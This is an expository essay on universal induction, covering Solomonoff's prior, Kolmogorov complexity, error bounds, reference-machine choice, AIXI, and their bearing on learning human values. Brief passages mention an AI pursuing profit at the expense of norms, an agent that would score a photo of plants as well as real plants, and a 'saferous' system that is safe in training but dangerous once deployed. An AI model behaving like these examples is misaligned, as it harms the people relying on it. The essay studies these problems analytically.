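# Universal induction as a basis for learning environment models and human values

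## What is universal induction, and why do value-learning researchers start from it?

Universal induction is a mathematical method for predicting data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and averages their predictions of what comes next. Ray Solomonoff published the method in 1964, and many writers call it Solomonoff induction. No real computer can carry it out exactly, but it is of theoretical interest because it describes a learner that begins with very few assumptions and can still learn any regularity that a program can express.

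Since about 2011, some AI safety researchers have also used this learner to study how a machine could learn what people value. They imagine a machine that already learns about its surroundings as well as theory allows. Whatever it still gets wrong is presumably due to a difficulty about values, which better prediction will not remove.

### A program as a hypothesis

Most questions about the unknown can be framed as predicting how a sequence continues, such as whether tomorrow will be wet given the weather so far, or whether the next raven will be black given the ravens already seen. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that even classification and the learning of general concepts reduce to this form. A hypothesis is then a rule for continuing the sequence, and a program is a rule written in enough detail for a machine to follow. For the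 sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, one program prints the square numbers, and another prints those four numbers and then zeros forever. Both fit the data, but the first prints 25 as the fifth number and the second prints 0.

Bayes' rule deals with such cases by making prior opinions explicit. For a hypothesis h and data D,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before any data arrive. P(D | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the sum of P(D | h)P(h) over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. The left-hand side, P(h | D), is the posterior. For a program that prints one fixed sequence, P(D | h) is 1 if the output matches the data and 0 if it does not. Updating therefore rules out the programs that don't match and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so any preference for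 the squares over "four numbers and then zeros" has to come from the prior.

*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) traces Solomonoff's choice of prior to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, which in Bayesian terms means giving none a prior of zero. Ockham's razor favours the simplest explanation, which means giving simpler hypotheses higher priors. A weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a program ℓ bits long satisfies both, since no program gets zero and each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is also the probability that ℓ tosses of a fair coin produce exactly that program.

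Program length gives a measure of simplicity for data as well. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a chosen universal computer U:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

A universal computer can run any program. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string x on one chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives a string of one million ones as an example of a simple object, because a few words describe it; the shortest description of a random string is the string itself, bit by bit. Choosing a different reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, although the constant may be large.

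No program computes K. Zvonkin and Levin show in their 1970 survey, *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, that one can only approximate it from above. One can run all the short programs for longer and longer and note the shortest that has printed x so far, but one can never tell whether a still shorter program will later print it. Solomonoff made the same point informally, saying that however long we have searched a sequence for patterns, another ten minutes might turn one up.

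### Two ways to write the universal prior

The universal prior is the probability that universal induction gives to data before seeing any of it. The first way to define it needs only a machine and a coin. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, much of which he had presented at a workshop in 1984, describes a universal machine with three tapes. It reads its input tape in one direction only, writes its output tape in one direction only, and does its working on the third. Nobody writes a program for it. Someone tosses a fair coin over and over and feeds the machine a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails. There is some probability that the output will begin with a given string x, and this is the universal prior probability of x:

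M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal for x if it makes the machine print x, perhaps with more to follow, and would fail to do so without its last bit. Using only minimal programs prevents double counting, because if p prints x, then so does p with any further bits on the end, and the probability of tossing p already includes the probability of tossing those longer programs. The predicted probability that the symbol b follows x is M(xb) / M(x).

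The second definition starts from hypotheses that assign probabilities instead of printing a fixed sequence. Write ν(x) for the probability that hypothesis ν gives to data beginning with x, and K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that describes ν. The prior is then a weighted mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), summing over all the hypotheses ν.

The prediction of ξ is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current weights. After each observation, one multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that observation, then rescales the weights.

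Loosely, the two definitions agree because a random program can begin with a description of ν and use the remaining coin tosses as the randomness from which ν generates data. More precisely, Sterkenburg (2026) states in *Solomonoff Induction* that varying the reference machine in the first definition gives the same class of functions as varying the computable weights in the second.

Sterkenburg uses this result to question whether universal induction justifies a preference for simplicity. Replacing the fair coin with other computable sources of chance yields the same class, but without the simple link between probability and program length. The proofs that the method predicts well rely on every hypothesis having positive weight, and it is unclear what a preference for short programs adds to them. This seems a fair objection to treating universal induction as a proof of Ockham's razor, though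 it doesn't make the method's predictions any less accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose only four programs matter. A real universal machine has infinitely many, and the program lengths here are invented, but the arithmetic is the same. Program A prints 1 forever. Program B prints 10 repeatedly. Program C prints 10 once and then 1 forever. Program D copies the rest of its input, which consists of coin tosses, to its output, so it amounts to the hypothesis that the data are random. The observed bits are 1, 0, 1.

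| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Probability of 101 | Weight × probability | Posterior | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 forever | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| B: 10 repeated | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 4/128 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C: 10, then 1 forever | 7 | 1/128 | 1 | 1/128 | 1/6 | 1 |
| D: copy coin tosses | 4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/128 | 1/6 | 0 or 1, evenly |

The products add up to 6/128, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The probability that the next bit is 0 is 3/4, with 2/3 coming from B and half of 1/6 from D. Program A is the shortest and began with the most weight, but the second bit eliminated it. D began with twice the weight of B, but its weight halves at every step because a random source gives each bit a probability of 1/2.

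If the fourth bit is 0, C drops out and B outweighs D by eight to one, so the fifth bit will be 1 with probability 17/18. If the fourth bit is 1, B drops out and C outweighs D by two to one, so that probability is 5/6.

Program D also shows how the two definitions of the prior match. Under the coin-tossing definition, D outputs 101 when the tosses produce its four bits followed by 1, 0, 1. Together these make a seven-bit program with weight 1/128. Under the mixture definition, the random hypothesis has weight 1/16 and gives 101 a probability of 1/8, and the product is again 1/128.

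A six-bit program E that prints 101 and then runs forever without printing anything more has weight 2/128. Adding it raises the total for 101 to 8/128 but leaves the totals for 1010 and 1011 at 9/256 and 3/256. The predictions for the next bit are now 9/16 for a 0 and 3/16 for a 1, which add up to only 3/4. A probability assignment whose total can be less than 1 in this way is called a semimeasure. We could exclude E from this small example because we know it prints nothing more, but we can't exclude all such programs in general, since no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print again.

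### What Solomonoff did and what Levin made rigorous

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four models of induction. One was a Bayesian model whose priors depend on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. He acknowledged in the abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented." Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, explain one of the gaps. Solomonoff's first machines used markers to show where the input ended, so any string could be a program. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^(−n), so the weights for each length add up to 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff used ad hoc correction factors to deal with this. About 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, solved the problem with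 one-way machines. He also proved that the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below include a universal one. For any other semimeasure in this class, the universal one assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the value that the other assigns. Zvonkin and Levin note that computable probability measures have no universal member, and give this as one reason for introducing the wider class.

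The reason is an argument that Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, and the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable. Levin allowed programs that may stall, which gave him a class of hypotheses that a machine can list and that contains its own universal mixture. Solomonoff welcomed the new formalism but disliked the missing probability, so he kept rescaling the predictions to add up to 1. In the example above, rescaling restores 3/4 and 1/4.

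### From prediction to values

Unlike a predictor, an agent acts as well as observes. In Hutter's set-up, time runs in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation, such as a camera image. The agent also receives a reward, a number that might be +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. An environment model is a program that gives the probabilities of observations for any sequence of actions. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, applies universal induction to such programs and plans for the most reward.

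A reward reaches the agent from outside, whereas a utility function is a rule that scores histories or states of the world, and the agent tries to maximize the expected score. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) defends utility functions as a general language for ethics because they can express any preferences that rank every pair of outcomes without going in circles. Preferences that break those conditions do not pick out a best outcome anyway. Utility functions can also resolve conflicts between ethical rules.

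It is hard to know which function to write down. Hibbard imagines a chief executive who tells a very capable AI system to maximise profits. Most people given that instruction would weigh it against norms such as not stealing. The machine would respect those norms only to the extent that breaking them reduced profits. Hibbard thinks a longer list of instructions would not be enough, because people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that the machine should learn those values statistically.

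The value-learning problem is how to make a machine learn what people value and act on it. Hutter comes close to it when he remarks in passing that, except in special cases, nobody knows the utility function or the environment in advance. AIXI learns about an unknown environment but takes the reward as given. In value learning, both the environment and the values are unknown, and the two problems are hard to separate.

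An agent might tend a greenhouse for someone who wants living tomato plants, using numbers from a camera and a thermometer. It represents the plants only as part of its model, which is whatever program best predicts those numbers. If its utility function scores the camera's numbers, a photograph of healthy plants in front of the lens scores as well as the plants. To score the plants themselves, the function has to refer to something inside the model. The agent also gets its evidence about the grower's wishes through the camera. It can infer very little from seeing the grower open a window until its model includes a person who feels the heat, has beliefs about ventilation and wants something. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that treats its history as evidence about its own utility function, and that agent depends on its model in the same way.

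Hibbard adds that learned models make the designer's job harder. Engineers designed most of the environment model in Google's self-driving car of 2014, so they could write a rule telling the car to wait for a cyclist coming up on its right. Nobody can write such a rule for a learned model that people do not understand. Universal induction is the extreme case, because its best program may predict every pixel and contain nothing that a reader would recognise as a tomato or a grower.

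### Why assume unlimited computing power?

Universal induction could not run on any physical device, but an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, argues that studying such methods can still clarify a problem. The entry is about *unbounded analysis*, the study of programs that would need impossibly large computers, and its main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow necessarily from another, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a program that would play perfectly if it had time to search every line of legal play to the end. The program was useless in practice, and it took another 47 years and several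 new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but after Shannon people knew what kind of work playing chess was. On this view, research on values is still at Poe's stage, since nobody can write a program that would behave well even on an impossibly large computer.

Hutter points out that infinite computing power would not make every problem trivial. It would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because even stating those problems precisely is hard. Value learning surely presents the same difficulty, and exhaustive search helps only when someone has specified what to search for.

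Universal induction lets theorists assume an agent that predicts very well, and study the problems that remain. The agent's total expected prediction error stays finite whenever a computable process generates the data. If such an agent still pursues the wrong thing, slow hardware can't be the cause. The Alignment Forum's entry treats AIXI as a watershed because it was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, and so the first that theorists could use to show precisely how an agent's aims differ from those of its makers.

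The same entry also describes the method's drawbacks. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose can go unnoticed. An idealisation can also leave out the part of the problem that was confusing. AIXI, for example, is defined as separate from its environment, and the two exchange only actions and observations. If the agent can drop an anvil on its own head, the specification is no longer complete. Sterkenburg has a more basic reservation, which is that the method is universal only for data that some computable process generates. It is hard to judge whether data from nature always meets this condition.

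The warning in *unbounded analysis* most relevant to work on values concerns an imaginary programmer who writes a chess program around a symbol for the "ideal goodness" of each move. The programmer can write the code that displays the board and accepts the opponent's moves, but not the code that computes goodness, because the symbol doesn't specify how to compute it. A formula with a symbol for human values has the same problem until someone can say how to compute that symbol, however long the computation takes.

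## How good are its predictions, and how far do they depend on the choice of programming language?

Researchers who assume a near-perfect predictor to isolate the difficulties about values rely on a proven limit on its errors. The proof is a few lines long, but the limit depends on the length of a program, which varies with the programming language.

### How far the mixture can fall behind

The mixture ξ adds up the weighted probabilities of all the hypotheses. None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For every hypothesis ν and every string x,

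ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).

Mathematicians call this property dominance. To get from it to a limit on errors, we need a way of scoring predictions. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that then appeared. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two. Adding up the losses amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and the product of the step-by-step probabilities is the probability of the whole string. The total loss of ν is therefore −log₂ ν(x), and that of the mixture is −log₂ ξ(x). Dominance limits the difference:

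log₂ [ν(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ K(ν).

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with ν. The same argument works for any other set of weights. The mixture's regret against a hypothesis with prior weight w is at most −log₂ w.

In the earlier example with four programs, the mixture gave 101 a probability of 6/128, which is a loss of about 4.4 bits. Program B, which prints 10 repeatedly, lost nothing. B is five bits long, so the mixture's loss can never exceed B's by more than five bits. If the data keep alternating, the mixture's total loss approaches five bits while its predictions become almost perfect.

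For a hypothesis with a 100-bit description, the ceiling is 100 bits over an unlimited future. If the hypothesis prints one fixed sequence and the data follow it, someone who always bets on the bit to which the mixture gives the higher probability can lose at most 100 bets. Each lost bet means that the mixture gave the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which uses up at least one of the 100 bits.

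This argument does not require the hypothesis to be true, so Sterkenburg treats it as a result about how the mixture performs relative to the predictors in its pool. On any sequence, the mixture does nearly as well as each of these predictors, although all of them may do badly.

A source that involves chance needs a different measure, since even a perfect forecaster of a fair coin loses one bit per toss. Suppose that a computable source μ generates the data. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter give it in a form equivalent to

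Σ_t E[ Σ_b (M(b | x_<t) − μ(b | x_<t))² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1).

Here x_<t is the data before step t, b runs over the possible next symbols, E is the average over the data that μ might generate, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ.

Most of the proof again uses dominance, which implies that the expected total extra log loss against μ is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in units of the natural logarithm. This total is the sum of the expected extra losses at each step, each of which is at least as large as the squared error at that step. For example, if the true chances are 0.5 and 0.5 and the prediction is 0.6 and 0.4, the expected extra loss is 0.0204 and the squared error, summed over the two outcomes, is 0.02.

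For a source with a 100-bit description, the summed squared error is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3, plus the constant. A prediction that is off by 0.1, as in that example, adds 0.02 to the sum, so 69.3 allows about 3,500 such predictions. An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can be finite only if the terms approach zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

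### What the ceiling leaves open

The bound limits the total error but not its timing. For example, a source that prints a million 1s and then 0s forever has a short program, because the number one million has a short description. After the last 1, any sensible predictor will wrongly be nearly certain that another 1 comes next.

Universal induction does allow for such a switch, in a rather odd way. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n 1s, the probability it gives to a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. A 0 is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, a number with no comparably short description. Both probabilities are tiny, but Hutter points out that these peaks make the probability of error approach zero more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. In practice, someone who faces an unknown source also doesn't know K(μ), so they can't say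 how high the ceiling on total error is.

Past data can lower the bound on future error. After n observations, the expected future error is at most about [K(μ | x) + K(n)] ln 2, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ given the data so far, x. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound is proportional to a million. After one showing, a short program can copy the picture from the past data, so very little error remains. If the source later switches to something unrelated, the past data helps little, and the bound is nearly as high as it was at the start.

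The squared-error bound also assumes realizability, meaning that the true source is among the learner's hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter relax this assumption a little. If some computable predictor converges to the true probabilities of an uncomputable source (in the sense that its total expected extra loss does not grow too quickly), universal induction converges too. It can therefore learn a coin's bias even when that bias is a number no program can compute, because simple computable rules learn it.

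The regret bound still holds when every computable predictor does badly, but it may be of little use. Hutter describes a sequence in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits, but in 2009 Hutter listed it as an open question whether universal induction would. The regret bound alone doesn't answer this question, because it compares only total losses. The mixture could do better than a simple copying rule on the odd bits and worse on the even ones.

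### Changing the reference machine

All these ceilings contain K, and K depends on the reference machine. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length of an interpreter that lets U run programs written for V. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The same step gives M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x). By the dominance argument, a predictor that uses U loses at most c bits more than one that uses V, whatever the data.

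But the constant c has no upper limit. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. For example, given a random string of a million bits, someone could build a machine that prints the string whenever the program begins with 0, and otherwise skips the first bit and runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is universal, since it can run any ordinary program with one extra bit added at the front. The string's complexity is about a million bits on an ordinary machine, but only one bit on this one.

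Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses the free choice of programming language to get opposite predictions from the same data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but expecting the next one to be grue means expecting it to be blue. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine, on which an endless run of 0s is simpler than some 0s followed by 1s, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the second sequence is simpler.

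A gruesome machine might print a thousand 0s and then 1s forever if the program begins with 0, and otherwise run the rest of the program as the natural machine would. Suppose the natural machine gives a thousand 0s a prior probability of 1/1,024, nearly all of it from programs that go on printing 0s. After a thousand 0s, the natural prior makes another 0 very likely, while the gruesome prior gives odds of 1,024 to 1 on a 1. If a 0 appears, the gruesome program is ruled out and the two priors agree exactly from then on. Over the whole record, the gruesome prior loses just one bit more than the natural one, because the higher probability it gave the first thousand 0s offsets most of its loss on the next digit. So a prior can have a small total regret and still give the wrong digit a probability near 1 at one step.

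The disagreement can also last much longer. A machine could run ordinary programs only after a 10,000-bit preamble and use its shorter codes for programs that switch to 1s after one 0, after two 0s, and so on. Its prior can make a 1 more likely than a 0 after each of the first 10,000 zeros and be wrong every time.

Defenders of the method reply that such differences eventually disappear. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they agree about which events have probability zero. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that their predictions about the whole future converge, with probability 1 according to either prior. Neth grants this, but notes that convergence gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after any finite number of emeralds. Sterkenburg adds that any two universal predictors never come to agree on some sequences.

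Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short string, someone can choose a machine that predicts any finite continuation. They propose putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the data so that the string is no longer short. This should help if the machine was chosen first. But someone can just as easily choose a machine that predicts badly from the longer string, so a defender of universal induction still needs a reason to prefer one machine to another. Hutter called the search for "natural" machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

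### Does the method justify Occam's razor?

Rathmanner and Hutter think that universal induction provides "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". They begin by giving every program of some large length ℓ the same weight, 2^(−ℓ). There are 2^n ways to pad a program that is n bits shorter than ℓ, so it gets 2^n times that weight. Equal weighting therefore seems to produce a preference for short programs.

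But the impartiality is only between strings of bits in one programming language. On a machine where a sequence that switches from 0s to 1s has a shorter program than one that stays at 0, the same reasoning favours predicting the switch.

The dominance argument also supports Sterkenburg's objection, made in 2016 and again in 2026, that the proofs need only positive weights, not a preference for short programs. If we swapped the weights of a 10-bit hypothesis and a 1,000-bit one, their ceilings would swap too, but both would stay finite and the predictor would still converge in either case.

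There are still two arguments for simplicity. First, every prior must eventually give very little weight to long programs, in any language, because the weights of infinitely many hypotheses can add up to 1 only if all but finitely many are tiny. This is a weak form of Occam's razor, since it permits any ranking among the first billion hypotheses. Second, the weights determine the ceilings, so a prior that favours short programs has low ceilings for sources with short descriptions. That is an advantage if the sources we meet have short descriptions in the chosen language, but whether they do is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

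The past success of simple theories does not by itself justify expecting them to succeed again. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why by counting. Suppose that an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and that we have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value at 0. Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, but the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19, fits equally well and turns 0 into 9. The same count applies when each observation is an entire past learning problem. Whatever methods worked before, equally many functions fit that record and give each possible answer to the next problem. A learner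 therefore has to start with some bias that it did not get from data.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of universal induction cannot combine two of their replies to critics. They usually answer the objection that predictions depend on the choice of programming language by pointing to long-run convergence. When critics object that nobody can compute the universal prior, defenders point to computable approximations.

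By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences. They then disagree about what is possible, so the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, in that case, at least one of the two must give a positive probability to their moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data. A defender could insist on approximations that all exclude the same sequences, but that means assuming in advance that certain computable patterns will not occur, and universal induction was attractive because it needed no such assumption.

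A referee of Neth's paper suggested that a reasoner might escape the dilemma by holding the universal prior and using approximations only to work out what it implies, much as an engineer uses 3.14 without believing that π equals 3.14. Neth agrees that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that it is possible. A physical agent can presumably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear in what sense an uncomputable prior could be the agent's own.

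The dilemma shows that approximations may disagree, but not that the ones people actually use are diverging. Still, Sterkenburg accepts the argument and makes the case for approximations look weaker. For any computable predictor, some choice of reference machine and limit on computation makes it count as an approximation to universal induction, so the advice to approximate the universal prior rules out no method. To make the advice useful, someone must argue for a particular machine or approximation, which means arguing for a particular bias.

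### Starting from what the observer already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no language is simple in an absolute sense, and offer a different defence. Their reference machine has an extra read-only tape, called an oracle, that holds everything the observer already has, such as documents, data, software and interpreters for other languages. A program is short if it can find most of what it needs on the tape. For example, writing out the text of *Hamlet* takes many bits, but pointing to a copy on the tape takes very few.

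Write q for the contents of the tape and M^q for the universal prior on this machine. Let p be the code of any rival predictor. On any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] + constant,

where M^(p,q) has both p and q on its tape. The logarithm is the number of bits that access to p would save a universal predictor that already has q. It measures the information about the data that p contains and q lacks.

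The proof again uses dominance. A universal predictor with p on its tape can run p, so its loss exceeds p's by at most a constant. Adding q to the tape increases the loss by at most another constant, because programs can ignore q. So p's lead over M^q is at most the benefit of having p's code on the tape, plus a constant.

A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code contains facts about the data that the observer lacks, such as next year's sports results. By a companion theorem, no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to produce such facts. If people who design predictors are computable processes and everything they know is on the tape, they should not expect to design anything much better than M^q. An older ceiling on the rival's advantage used the length of the rival's code, which becomes infinite if the code includes an endless supply of irrelevant random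 digits, while the new ceiling stays small. The new ceiling also falls when the observer knows more. If our 100-bit hypothesis is already on the tape, the ceiling drops from 100 bits to roughly the length of the hypothesis's address on the tape.

This lets Ebtekar and colleagues defend short programs by arguing only that no available alternative would predict much better, rather than that short programs are more likely to be true. They prefer this argument to Solomonoff's bound for computable sources because an observer's knowledge limits which predictors the observer can build, but not what the world is like. This seems the strongest defence discussed here, although it leaves several of the earlier difficulties unresolved.

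Someone must still choose the machine that reads the tape. Ebtekar and colleagues propose one that everyone could agree on, that is easy to build from physical parts, and that keeps the constants in their theorems small. A gruesome machine satisfies the same theorems with larger constants. M^q is also uncomputable, so it is not among the predictors that an observer could run. Sterkenburg raises this objection against earlier claims of optimality, and it appears to apply here too. Ebtekar and colleagues present M^q as an ideal for unlimited computing power, so Neth's dilemma remains for anyone whose computing power is limited.

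The theorem also holds only for log loss. If we count wrong guesses instead, there is a sequence on which M^q guesses every bit wrongly, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. This failure doesn't show up under log loss, because a prediction near 1/2 incurs a loss of only about one bit, whereas "always 0" incurs an infinite loss at the first 1. No program with access to q can generate such a sequence, and the authors doubt that one would arise naturally.

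Ebtekar and colleagues also show that supplying background knowledge as extra input can give very different predictions from supplying it as earlier data in the sequence, though Rathmanner and Hutter had considered the two nearly equivalent. If a long run of 0s comes earlier in the sequence, the predictor assigns almost all the probability to another 0. If the same run is supplied as extra input and prediction starts afresh, a 1 keeps a substantial probability, because the new sequence might follow a different rule.

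The paper also describes a safety version of the grue problem. Developers train an AI system on safe responses, and some condition E holds throughout training but not once the system is in use. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. The training data fit both words equally well. On a tape full of human writing, "safe" presumably has the shorter description, so a universal predictor would favour it. But the theorem allows a few bits of loss at any time, and all of that loss could fall on the first response after E ends.

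## How does a universal predictor learn a model of an environment in which it acts?

So far, the learner's predictions have not affected the data, and it has seen the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly. But an agent's actions affect what it sees, and it never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently. The bounds on prediction error still hold almost unchanged in this setting, but they no longer guarantee that the learner does well.

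### Programs that respond to actions

Someone who knows the probability of every observation after every sequence of actions can calculate the best action, though the calculation may be very long. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposed AIXI, which uses a universal mixture when these probabilities are unknown.

A program that models an environment must read the agent's actions as well as output observations. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes the agent's observations on the other. The environment's response in cycle 5 may depend on the actions in cycles 1 to 5, but not on later actions. Any program that meets this condition is a hypothesis about the environment.

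Let a_t be the action in cycle t, and e_t the observation that follows it, including the reward r_t. The mixture over environment models is

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t), summing over all environment models ν.

Here w(ν) is the prior weight of ν, for instance 2^(−K(ν)). The expression after it is the probability that ν assigns to those observations if the agent takes those actions. The double bar separates what a model predicts from what it receives as input. Since the models do not predict actions, the agent learns nothing about its environment merely from choosing an action.

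After a history h, the weight of each model becomes

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h),

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that ν and the mixture give to the observations in h, given the actions in h. This is the same update as before. What is new is the planning formula, which gives AIXI's next action:

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_t…e_m | h ‖ a_t…a_m).

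The argmax picks the action that maximises the expression to its right, and m is the last cycle for which the agent plans. Each sum runs over the possible observations in a cycle, and ξ(… | h ‖ …) gives their probabilities, given the history and the planned actions. The maximisations alternate with the sums because the agent will see e_t before it chooses a_{t+1}. To evaluate the formula, one starts from the last cycle and works backwards.

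A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, and its value is the total reward expected from following it. Most later papers drop the fixed last cycle, give less weight to distant rewards, and scale values to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is then a policy with the highest possible value in the mixture ξ, and no computer can compute it exactly.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has four cycles and two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. Only two environment models matter, Rich and Empty. The right lever gives a reward of 1 in Rich and 0 in Empty. A lamp can light only in the first cycle. It is certain to light in Rich and has an even chance of lighting in Empty.

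The agent pulls the left lever first, receives 1/2, and sees the lamp light.

| Model | Length in bits | Prior weight | Probability of lamp and reward | Weight × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/3 |
| Empty | 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2/32 | 2/3 |

Three cycles remain. If the agent pulls the left lever every time, it gets 1.5. If it tries the right lever now, it finds out which environment it is in. In Rich it keeps pulling right and gets 3. In Empty it gets 0 from that pull, then returns to the left lever for a total of 1. Trying the right lever now therefore has an expected reward of 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1, or about 1.67. The expected reward falls to 1.5 if the agent waits one cycle to try it, and to 1.33 if it waits until the last cycle. AIXI therefore pulls the right lever now.

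In a single cycle, the right lever is worth only 1/3 and the left one 1/2. The agent still tries the right lever, without a separate rule telling it to explore, because its plan includes how it will use the information.

Suppose Trap replaces Empty. In Trap, pulling the right lever breaks the machine, so every later reward is 0. Trying the right lever now has an expected reward of 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 from pulling left. The agent will always pull left, however long its lifetime, because the right lever offers a one-third chance of 1 per cycle, while the left lever gives a certain 1/2.

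### Predictions converge only for the actions taken

In this second version, the two models make the same predictions as long as the agent pulls left. The agent's predictions are perfect from then on, but its probabilities for Rich and Trap stay at 1/3 and 2/3 forever. If the environment is Rich, the agent misses half of the available reward and never receives evidence of its mistake.

The general theorem has the same limitation. Solomonoff's bound on squared error still holds if the true environment μ is computable. The proof does not change, because the actions are what Hutter calls "pure spectators" in it. So the agent's predictions about what follows its actions converge to the truth, however it chooses those actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy also converges to the true value.

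To choose well, the agent also needs good estimates for the actions it does not take. Hutter recognized this difficulty in 2003 and called an environment "uniform" if predictions for untried actions improve along with predictions for the actions taken. He conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform.

Even in an environment without dangers, an agent can need far more time than a predictor. Suppose a lock has a 20-bit code and gives a reward of 1 for the correct code and 0 for any other. A predictor that sees the code printed repeatedly loses roughly 20 bits in total. An agent that has to guess the code learns from each failure only that one of 1,048,576 codes is wrong, and for some codes it will fail more than a million times before it succeeds. Hutter uses a similar example to show that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on K(μ) alone.

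This makes it harder to isolate the difficulties about values by assuming a near-perfect predictor. An agent that tends a greenhouse may predict the grower's reactions to its usual behaviour very well and still be wrong about how the grower would react to something it has never done. It has some basis for predicting that reaction, because a short program that explains the grower's past reactions also makes predictions about new cases. But the theorem does not guarantee that those predictions are right.

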